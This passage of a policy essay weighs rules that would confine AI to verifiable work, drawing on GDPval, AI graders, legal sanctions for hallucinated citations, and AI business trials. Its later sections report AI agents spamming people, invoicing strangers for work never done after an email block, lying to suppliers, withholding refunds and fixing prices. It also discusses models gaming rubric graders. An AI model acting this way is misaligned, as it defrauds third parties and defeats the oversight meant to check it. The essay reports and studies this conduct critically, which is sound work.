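The theory depends on human checking remaining scarce, and Catalini and colleagues think it may become scarcer. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so if AI takes over routine tasks, fewer people will become competent checkers. Meanwhile, senior staff turn their experience into training data for the systems that replace them.

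GDPval suggests that experts have more time for checking than this implies, because those who no longer do the work themselves can spend that time checking it. At the April 2026 success rate, an expert who checked every output and redid the failures could complete about two and a half tasks in the time that one used to take. The existing workforce could therefore more than double its output of such work without skipping any checks. It couldn't increase that output tenfold and still check everything, and agents can already produce far more than people ask for.

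The time per check may also fall. Patwardhan and colleagues averaged the time experts took on their first look at each question, and they expect reviewers to get faster as they become familiar with the work. AI can also do some of the checking. When they told GPT-5 to inspect its own files before submitting, the share of runs in which it looked at the finished pages rose from 15 to 97 per cent. This eliminated the stray black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs, and human graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. But a reviewer would notice such faults in seconds, so removing them saves little of the 109 minutes.

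The assumption looks strongest for work whose quality shows only after a delay. Even a large team of experts can't find out this year whether a five-year plan was sound. When a document's faults are visible on the page, as in a contract, a bigger team can read it faster, so scarcity depends partly on how much firms are willing to pay.

Catalini and colleagues also argue that AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code because people could verify the results in seconds. This explanation fits code well but chat less well, because much of what people ask Claude for is guidance and explanations they can't easily judge. People seem willing to rely on unchecked output even without pressure from competitors.

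### Pursuing only what can be measured

More checkers would not solve the problem that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at goals that people can measure over short periods, because a system can try many strategies and keep those that work. A system can learn this way which message persuades a voter to support a candidate, but not whether supporting that candidate will bring about the kind of society the voter wants, since nobody can run that experiment thousands of times.

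Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure, and Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap. Police forces would get better at reducing reported crime, and companies at increasing reported profit, while both figures became worse guides to what people cared about. People would notice some of these failures and correct the measures, but he thought human reasoning might gradually lose its ability to steer institutions that had become very good at hitting their targets.

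His argument counts against a confinement rule, because such a rule would direct the most capable systems towards goals that are easy to measure. A police force could use AI to lower the number of reported crimes, since anyone can check the number, but could not ask it how to make the city safer. The people responsible for making the city safer would have to work at their old pace while measurable work sped up.

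A defender of the rule could answer that a low crime figure is a poor check on police work. One of Wei's conditions for easy verification is that the check tracks real quality closely, and a rule that applied this condition would exclude such targets. That answer is sound but incomplete, because someone would have to decide which measures track quality and keep reviewing them as AI systems learned to exploit them. That work is itself hard to verify, so under the rule people would have to do it without the best AI.

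Nor would dropping the rule remove the difficulty, because developers also need something to measure when they train a model to give advice.

### Rubrics and AI graders

Developers increasingly get that measurement from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. An expert writes the rubric for a particular task. A legal memo, for example, might earn points for identifying the right deadline and citing the clause that sets it. The model being trained attempts the task many times, a second model marks each attempt against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Legal memos then have most of the features that make code easy to train on, because the marking is quick and can run on thousands of attempts at once.

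GDPval's task writers produced rubrics of this sort to make the human grading more consistent. OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 further to see whether it would do better on GDPval, and it did. This shows that training can raise scores on professional work, but OpenAI didn't say what reward it used, so we can't tell whether rubrics were responsible.

The weak point is the automated grader. On average, OpenAI's grader agreed with experts only 5 points less than human graders did. But Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed less well on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, probably because it was built on GPT-5 and models tend to favour their own answers. Agreement between humans also fell as models improved, because the differences became harder to see. Training pushes a model towards the kind of work on which its grader is least reliable. In 2025, OpenAI said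 the automated grader was not reliable enough to replace experts.

AI graders have since become routine. A panel of them judges GDPval-AA, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers when OpenAI compared its models with Anthropic's on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. OpenAI adjusted those scores for length, presumably because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion without being more useful to a doctor.

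GPT-5.5 has been graded on GDPval both ways. It had 84.9 per cent wins or ties in OpenAI's April figures. Its GDPval-AA rating in July was 1,494, which implies that AI judges would prefer its work to an expert's about 94 per cent of the time. The gap doesn't prove that AI judges are more generous, because the two tests ran the model differently, but it does mean that a GDPval-AA rating shouldn't be read as a forecast of what professionals would think. Using a panel of three judges reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but it doesn't remove blind spots the judges share, which Catalini and colleagues warn is a risk when AI systems check each other.

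Different scores for professional work can also favor different models. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On AA-Briefcase, which tests models on multi-week projects, Astra scored higher than Sol on the rubric and on quality of analysis but lower on presentation. On GDPval-AA, Astra scored about 45 points lower than Sol. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took far fewer steps on those tasks, which may explain the drop. These scores don't show whether Astra would give a client better advice.

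Astra looks less capable when its work is graded against fixed criteria than when it is compared with other people's. A 45-point fall still leaves it around 1,700 on GDPval-AA, far above the rating for human experts. But on GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about professional documents, it met every criterion in only 31 per cent of attempts. The tasks differ, and experts might sometimes miss a criterion too, but a reader who relies on a document needs it to meet the important criteria, whether or not a judge would prefer it to someone else's.

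A rubric makes work checkable when each criterion has a definite answer and the list covers what matters. For example, a grader can check whether a spreadsheet's totals match its source files. But if the criterion is that a memo "considers the main risks", a grader can award the point even when the memo misjudges all of them, so the score doesn't show that the analysis is sound. Much professional work involves both kinds of criteria, so rubrics will probably make parts of a task checkable more often than whole tasks.

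This distinction would matter under a strict rule, because a developer could attach a rubric and an AI grader to strategic advice and present the result as verifiable work. An auditor could guard against this by having experts judge a sample of outputs without seeing the scores, then testing whether high scores predict the experts' approval. The auditor would have to do this both before and after training, because a rubric that tracked quality at first may stop doing so once a model has learned to score well on it. Where experts agree with each other only 71 per cent of the time, their approval can't show that a rubric is much more reliable than they are.

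## Legal work: court sanctions, licences and chatbots that give advice

Lawyers already face more checking than most professionals. Opponents look for mistakes in their filings, judges rule on their arguments, and regulators can take away their licences. Law is therefore a good test of how much of a profession's work can be checked easily, and of whether people obey rules about AI when they can be punished for breaking them.

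### The parts of a legal argument

Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts AI's legal mistakes by what catches them. A program can catch an invented case by looking it up. Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, has a tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records. If the case is real, somebody has to read it to check that it supports the point. To find out whether a later court overturned it, lawyers use a citator, a database of how courts have treated earlier decisions. If a brief concedes a point the client didn't need to give up, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice.

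The table adds two other common tasks and applies the strict and moderate versions of the confinement rule.

| Question about the work | How someone can check it | Strict rule | Moderate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cited case exist? | Look it up | Allows | Allows |
| Is it still good law? | Use a citator | Allows | Allows |
| Does a contract clause match the firm's template? | Compare the texts by program | Allows | Allows |
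| Does the case support the claim? | Read the case | Forbids | Allows |
| Does a debt claim meet the legal requirements? | Read the filings | Forbids | Allows |
| Should the client settle, sue or concede a point? | Ask a lawyer who knows the case; even the outcome may not settle it | Forbids | Forbids |

A rule that closed law as a field would forbid all six.

But lawyers rarely get these parts separately. A draft brief contains both citations that anyone can look up and a choice of arguments that hardly anyone can check. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points needlessly. These errors look like ordinary legal writing. In October 2026 the testing company Vals AI ran models on Harvey's benchmark of longer legal tasks, and the best one fully passed only about a quarter, according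 to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026).

Expert approval of an AI's answers is a poor substitute for checking its advice. Stanford Report (2026) describes a blind test in which 16 contract-law professors wrote 40 questions that students might ask, answered them, and judged the answers without knowing which came from AI. The professors preferred the AI's answer in about three quarters of 2,918 comparisons, as Boston notes in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*. The result is impressive, but the professors were judging explanations of the law for students, whereas a client needs to know what to do.

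### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources first. Each of the 127 students completed two tasks without AI and two with each tool, and the researchers marked the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

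LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports the preprint's results. On four of the six tasks, quality rose by about 10 to 28 per cent with o1-preview and by 8 to 15 per cent with Vincent. On five tasks, o1-preview cut the time taken by 12 to 28 per cent and Vincent cut it by 14 to 37 per cent. Neither tool improved the quality of the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract the students drafted.

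The improvement was mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Evidence on accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview helped when students had to analyse a single document in front of them. Work done with o1-preview also contained 11 hallucinations (invented material), compared with 3 in work done with Vincent. This complicates a confinement rule, because sloppy writing is often a sign of sloppy thinking, and a tool that improves the writing more than the accuracy may make errors harder to find.

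A later Minnesota trial with about 100 students examined whether using AI weakens the judgment people need to check its output. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students who used AI to summarise legal materials did that task 50 to 70 per cent better. They also did better on the next task, when nobody had AI. But when everyone used AI to revise a memo, weak memos tended to improve while some strong ones got worse. The students whose strong memos got worse had evidently accepted changes they should have rejected, even though they knew the material and had written the originals themselves.

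The most encouraging evidence for a moderate rule comes from a much narrower task, the review of default judgments. A court may grant the plaintiff a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, after checking that the claim meets certain legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 66 law students reviewed debt claims with or without an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement and cited the relevant passage in the filings. Those with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster.

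The citations probably matter a lot. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting the relevant parts of a complaint cut the time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. A developer could therefore make more legal work verifiable by having the system point to its evidence, though this doesn't always help enough. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, which could draw on a small set of relevant briefs, and found problems in 66 per cent of the answers.

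Worledge and colleagues also measured how well the court had been checking requests without AI. Of 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court had granted, 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment and another 10 per cent should have been for less money. The court's attorneys have to verify more than a dozen requirements in each case and spend about four minutes on it. The research assistants who prepared the correct answers needed 14 minutes. That is a short check by any reasonable threshold, but the court gets as many as 30,000 requests a year and doesn't have the staff for it. A rule that permits AI to do work because someone could check it would therefore permit this work even if nobody checked it.

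### What lawyers and their clients would lose

American lawyers earn $137 billion a year. If they spend half their time on the kind of drafting and analysis that Schwarcz and colleagues tested, and AI saves 12 to 37 per cent of that time, a rule that barred AI from legal work would cost roughly $8 billion to $25 billion a year in lawyers' time. The strict rule would cost nearly as much, because no program can check whether a memo is right. If a quarter to a half of the saving comes from work that depends on judgment about the client, the moderate rule would cost about $2 billion to $13 billion a year.

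Both the half and the quarter-to-half are guesses. The savings figures also come from students using models that are now two years old. With the 59 per cent saving calculated from GDPval, closing law to frontier AI would cost about $40 billion. But none of these figures subtracts the time that opponents and judges spend on other people's AI mistakes. In a ruling discussed in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York appeals court praised AI for saving costs and widening access to justice but warned that opponents and judges could lose "countless hours" to unchecked output.

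Wage figures don't cover people who have no lawyer. Worledge and colleagues cite an estimate that about three quarters of the 15 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve at least one person who can't afford a lawyer. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6 per cent of debt collection cases. For many of these people, the alternative to using AI is doing nothing.

Some people appear to have started using chatbots for their own legal work. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* compares ordinary federal cases with petitions from prisoners, who presumably have much less access to chatbots. It estimates that by 2025 the share of people representing themselves had risen by 6.6 percentage points in ordinary cases relative to prisoner petitions, and treats this as evidence that more people are doing their own legal work. This is consistent with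 AI making it easier to go to court alone, but the comparison can't show whether those people got better results than they otherwise would have.

The moderate rule would treat people without lawyers badly, because they have no competent person to check the AI's answers. A lawyer could ask an AI system whether a case supports a claim and then read the case, but a tenant facing eviction could not rely on the same answer. Legal-aid offices could help by providing someone to check it. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) reports a field study in which legal-aid professionals were given AI tools for a month; 90 per cent of respondents said they were more productive, and 75 per cent meant to continue using the tools. These results are self-reported, and legal aid reaches only some of the people who need it.

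### Punishing invented citations

Checking that a case exists takes seconds, and in the United States it is free. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the case would get enough publicity to stop others from making the same mistake, but he later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

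He looked back because of a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334.

The rate of new cases may have begun to fall. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. But Charlotin keeps finding older cases. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, about 230 more than the database held at the end of 2025. If he eventually finds 16 per cent more cases for the third quarter, its total will match the second quarter's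 current one. The second quarter's total will probably grow too, so a real fall is likely, but its size is uncertain.

More lawyers are using AI, so even a flat count would be an improvement. Hicks cites an industry report in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI tools at work, and a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates (law students working at firms) did so in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

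Punishment's role is harder to establish. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Penalties vary widely, and most are small. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports total recorded fines of just over $1.15 million, while the database had about 1,100 American cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026, which averages about $1,000 a case.

Penalties for AI-related errors vary widely. One lawyer had to pay over $55,000 of an opponent's legal fees, and the court recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. In another case, a federal appeals court only reminded a lawyer to take care, over the objection of a judge who counted "an astonishing number" of bad citations. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 cases and found that candour, delay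 and attempts to hide the error often affected how severe the penalty was. A lawyer deciding whether to spend another hour checking can't easily predict the penalty for a mistake.

Courts have also tried to give more people a reason to check citations, which was already easy to do. Currier (2026) quotes an *ABA Journal* report that judges have begun to criticise lawyers who fail to notice invented citations in their opponents' filings. In at least two cases, judges refused to award fees or grant relief to lawyers who hadn't pointed the errors out. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately.

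But the count mostly covers errors that are easy to find. The analysis in Legal Reader classed 53 per cent of 3,609 errors as invented citations, 26 per cent as misrepresentations of real cases and 20 per cent as false quotations. Nobody knows how many misrepresentations go unnoticed, because finding one requires reading the case, and a needless concession wouldn't appear in the database. If better models now invent fewer cases but still misread some, the total will fall faster than the harm. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports a similar warning alongside the falling numbers.

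The invented cases are still evidence against enforcing a moderate rule by trusting users to check. More than 800 of the database's cases involve licensed lawyers who skipped a check that takes seconds, despite their training, their duty to the court and the risk to their careers. Charlotin also lists a Georgia prosecutor whom the state's supreme court suspended from appearing before it for six months, and an arbitrator in Québec whose award a court annulled. Using a specialist product is no guarantee either, since his entries include lawyers who used LexisNexis and CoCounsel, both built for legal work.

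### Licences, and a bill for chatbots

American states allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice, and anyone else who gives it commits unauthorised practice of law. Legislators wrote these rules for people, and it isn't obvious who breaks them when a chatbot gives the advice.

A New York bill, S7263, would make a chatbot's "proprietor" liable for the professional advice it gives. The proprietor is whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that merely licenses the underlying technology (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). OpenAI would presumably be liable for advice from ChatGPT, whereas a start-up that built a legal chatbot on OpenAI's model would be liable for its own product. A confinement rule that exempted suppliers in this way would leave enforcement to thousands of small companies.

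The New York bill bars any "substantive" response that would count as unauthorised practice if a person gave it. Users could sue for actual damages, and recover legal fees if the violation was wilful. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* notes that a proprietor couldn't escape liability by telling users that the chatbot isn't human. Users would have to enforce the law themselves, which saves the state money but depends on their realising that the advice was bad, and people who lose a case they might have won often never do.

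The bill's wording also leaves room to relabel legal advice as information. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that courts would have to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. For example, if a chatbot explains how judges usually treat tenants who withhold rent, a tenant who is withholding rent will take that information as advice.

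A Senate committee approved the bill 6–0, according to StateScoop, and it reached its third reading on the Senate floor on 4 March 2026, the last step on record. The law firm Dechert pointed out that the bill still had to pass the Senate and the Assembly and go to the governor. It is therefore evidence of what some legislators want, but not yet of how such a law would work.

### OpenAI's clause on tailored advice

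OpenAI already has a rule that resembles the moderate version. In October 2025 it revised its *Usage policies* to prohibit "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A lawyer may therefore use ChatGPT for a client's case, but a business with no lawyer may not use it for the same purpose.

Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* explains that OpenAI's tools work as they did before the policy revision and that users can still ask them for legal advice. The law firm reads the revision as essentially an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* says Google and Anthropic use disclaimers for the same purpose.

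To enforce such a clause, a developer would have to find out who was asking and whether a professional would review the answer. Anyone can claim to be a lawyer. The developer could check licences and refuse everyone else, but it would then lose many ordinary users to rivals. OpenAI chose wording that leaves ChatGPT as useful as before and makes the user responsible. That choice is little evidence of whether a stricter block would work technically, but it suggests what a company will do about hard-to-verify work when it acts alone and nobody makes it do more.

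### Pressure to loosen the rules

England's legal regulator has taken the opposite approach to New York's legislators. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had allowed to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. The SRA said AI-driven services could be better, quicker and more affordable. Its chief executive expected Garfield to be the first of many such firms, according to the Law Society Gazette.

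Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. A client uploads invoices and contracts, and the system writes the letters and court documents and guides the client through the process. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* reports that clients have started more than 600 claims. In June 2026 a freelancer who had used Garfield won £7,000 from a hospitality business, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026). One win is almost no evidence of Garfield's quality. Comparing the success rate across all its claims with that of similar claims by people without help would be much more informative.

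The SRA's permission is narrow. According to The Legal AI Index's *Garfield.Law*, the AI doesn't propose case law, because it might invent cases, and named solicitors remain accountable for the work. The firm does one kind of work, in which the main facts are on an invoice and the sums are small, and its letters cost from £2. The SRA still took eight months to approve it. In effect, the SRA loosened the rule about who may do legal work but kept the AI to the parts that are easiest to check. A confinement rule could likewise license uses one at a time, although this would be slow if each took eight months.

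Competition on price gives firms a reason to want more such permissions. In Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Garfield's founder said law firms immediately saw that they could handle more small claims without hiring, and perhaps raise their margins. His forecast, though he is selling the product, suggests that some of the savings would go to firms rather than clients.

Evidence that clients are forcing the change is weaker. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, the share of privately employed American lawyers working outside the legal-services industry barely rose, from 28.7 per cent in 2019 to 29.0 per cent in 2024. A larger rise might be expected if companies were using AI to bring more work in-house and avoid outside lawyers' fees. The figures stop before the latest models, so pressure from clients may have come later.

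Lawyers can also use AI without permission, and sometimes without intending to. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report on a senior English prosecutor who cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. A firm that bans ChatGPT from its computers can hardly ban search engines too, and a rule about which tools lawyers may use becomes vague once ordinary software includes AI by default.

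### Liability for the user or a ban on the tool

For licensed lawyers in court, liability seems the better approach. It lets them keep the time savings that the trials found, and the opposing side has a reason to look for errors. It also applies whatever tool the lawyer used, which matters in a case like the prosecutor's. But liability has a mediocre record. The number of cases grew for more than two years after the first well-known punishment, and better models may have done more than fines to slow the growth.

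Liability works much less well for people who represent themselves. They account for 60 per cent of the American cases in the analysis that Legal Reader reports, and they have no licence to lose and often no money for a fine. In Charlotin's entries for spring 2026, courts mostly gave them warnings. People who are warned may learn to look up citations, but they still lack the training to judge whether an argument is good.

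Making users liable gives them little new reason for care when the advice never reaches a court, because somebody who follows bad advice about a lease already bears the loss. A ban would cover this advice, except where people got round it, but it would do the most harm to those who have no other help. Making the operator liable, as the New York bill would, puts the cost on a company that can improve the product. Combined with licences for narrow services such as Garfield, operator liability looks better than a general ban or OpenAI's clause, provided the law can define advice more clearly than the bill does.

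All of this suits ordinary mistakes, which are individually small and for which courts can order compensation afterwards. The confinement rule is for systems that might do serious and deliberate harm, and a penalty after such harm may come too late. Courts have punished lawyers for skipping a check, but many lawyers still skipped it. The confinement rule would need to block uses in advance, as the SRA did when it approved Garfield only for a limited kind of claim.

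## Management: AI advice to entrepreneurs and businesses run by AI agents

A debt claim like those Garfield handles ends with a payment or a ruling, but no such result shows whether a manager was right to open a second shop. If profits rise over the following year, the second shop may be the reason, or a competitor may have closed. The owner can't rerun the year without the second shop to find out.

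Even a long wait may not show a small business whether advice worked. Suppose a shop's monthly profit typically varies by 30 per cent around its average for reasons unrelated to management, and the owner follows advice that raises profit by 10 per cent. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, the owner would need about 140 months of accounts from before the change and 140 from after it. A chain with 500 shops could get an answer within a few months by trying the advice in half of them. A large company can therefore verify advice that a small one would struggle to check.

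Some of a manager's work is easier to check. If a manager puts the chance of more than 1,000 orders next month at 70 per cent, anyone can score the forecast when the month ends. One common score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, here 0.09 if there are more than 1,000 orders and 0.49 if there aren't. Averaged over many forecasts, it shows who forecasts well. Routine allocation is easier still to check, since a program can add up the cost of a delivery plan before any van leaves. But a forecast can help make itself true, because a manager who expects low demand orders less stock and then sells less. The score also arrives after the manager has acted, so it tests the forecaster's record but comes too late to stop the manager acting on a bad forecast.

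Hiring, priorities and strategy lack even that. A firm never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done, or what the projects it dropped would have earned, and it usually makes each big strategic choice only once.

### Two trials of AI advice

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The researchers randomly assigned each entrepreneur either a standard business guide or access over WhatsApp to an AI adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

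Even with 640 businesses, the researchers could not detect an average effect on revenue or profit, although they could rule out gains as large as some other studies had reported. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the assistant, while those doing well may have gained over 15 per cent. The gap between the two groups is better established than the size of the stronger group's gain.

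The two groups of owners differed in which suggestions they acted on. The split doesn't appear to come from the questions they asked or the advice they got. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers attribute the split to the owners' judgment.

A ban on AI business advice would have denied the stronger owners a gain of perhaps 15 per cent and spared the weaker ones a loss of nearly 10 per cent. If the two groups were equal in size, these effects would largely cancel out, and the average gain from the advice would be only about 2.5 per cent. The purpose of a moderate confinement rule would be to keep the gain and avoid the loss, but someone would have to know in advance which owners were competent to check the advice. Past profit was a rough guide in Kenya, but a government that licensed AI advice on that basis would give the best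 tools to the businesses already ahead.

Consultants at large firms, who have more training than most shopkeepers, made similar mistakes. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave 758 workers at the Boston Consulting Group realistic consulting tasks, to be done either with or without GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, those with AI completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work of 40 per cent higher quality than those without it. On a task beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. The tasks seemed about equally difficult, so the consultants could not easily tell which kind they were facing. A commentary from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard warns against trusting polished output too much.

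The researchers could measure those 19 points only because their task had a correct answer. A client who buys the same recommendation may never learn that it was bad.

Both trials used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. GDPval's rising scores suggest that current models would do better on tasks like the consultants', which came with a written brief. It is harder to predict whether they would do better for a struggling shopkeeper. If newer models make fewer bad suggestions, weak judgment does less damage, and the weaker owners might start to gain too, in which case both groups would lose something under the ban.

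### Agents that run a business

In newer trials, AI makes the decisions itself. For *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value, The Decoder reports.

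For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent customer-tracking software, and added shops in New York and London. Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. People could still manipulate the agent, and it still made legal errors. These customers were also mostly staff of the company that built it, so the profits are weak evidence of how it would do among strangers.

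Andon Labs has since given an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) judged the result about two weeks after the start. Some customers presumably came because an AI was in charge, and there was no second café without one to compare it with.

Agents did much worse when they had to find a business of their own. For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven leading models $300 and an unlocked computer and told it to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours the agents had no revenue and had used up nearly $3,200, mostly on the computing needed to run them. Almost all of them chose to stay idle for most of the time. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a programmers' forum and sent them spam. When email providers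 blocked Qwen 3.8, it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. The researchers voided the invoices at once. If a few recipients had paid, Qwen would have finished as the most successful business in the experiment.

### Profit as a check

A developer who wanted to sell AI managers under a confinement rule could call running a business verifiable work and offer profit as the test, since a bank balance takes seconds to read. Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business, shows how well that test would work, because it scores models by their bank balance. Each model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, dealing with suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. In a second version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at one location.

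The top score on Vending-Bench 2, which tests how well AI models run a simulated vending machine business, has almost doubled during 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 ended its simulated year with $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, and GPT-6 Astra now leads Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so the best model earns about a quarter of that.

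The next table sets the year-end balances of five models beside their conduct in the simulations.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes; broke 11 truces with competitors |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up price histories; misled suppliers about agreed terms |
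| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Promised refunds and withheld them; fixed the price of water |

The findings on Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which also found that none of the three colluded on prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing might break American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later.

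All five models deceived someone, and their balances range from $8,017 to $14,428, so the balance alone is no guide to a model's conduct. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 and still misled its suppliers.

Honest AI agents may earn less, but the evidence is thin. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier models, showed no sign of their other deceptions, and earned less. It also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, which Andon Labs lists among its robot tests, so it may have earned less because it was less able. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8's successor in the tests, Claude Fable 5, returned to the old tactics. It falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

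Andon Labs tells the models to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance, which encourages some of this behaviour. Telling them to deal honestly might change it, but somebody would then have to check whether they had done so, and couldn't do that from the bank balance.

Someone could read the agent's records instead, as Andon Labs does. One simulated year runs to many millions of tokens, and each million is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. That is a lot of reading to check a business whose balance ends the year below $16,000. Targeted searches would take much less time. If an agent tells a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price, a program can look for the rival's offer in the agent's inbox. This catches only the deceptions that an auditor has thought of, and an agent with something to hide would have an incentive to find others.

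Profit is an imprecise measure of business skill. Opus 5's average over five simulated years was uncertain by about $2,100 either way, although every run began from the same position. A real owner can't repeat a year to get an average.

So profit is not enough as the only check, just as the crime figures are not in Christiano's example. Here the harm falls on suppliers and customers, and it is small when the business is a vending machine. A company that let an agent negotiate all its contracts could do far more harm before anyone complained.

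### What companies would lose now

So far, companies seem to see only modest returns from AI in their accounts. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 (IDM, *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 2026). *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. Only 37 per cent of respondents said AI had affected their company's operating profit. The figure was 39 per cent in the previous edition (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), a difference too small to mean much in a survey of this size.

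These answers cover every use of AI, including programming, which the rule would allow. Companies are most often scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, at 10 to 12 per cent of respondents each. If nearly two thirds of companies see no effect on profit from all their uses of AI combined, losing AI advice on strategy would probably not show in most companies' accounts this year, especially since so little of Claude's use is for management.

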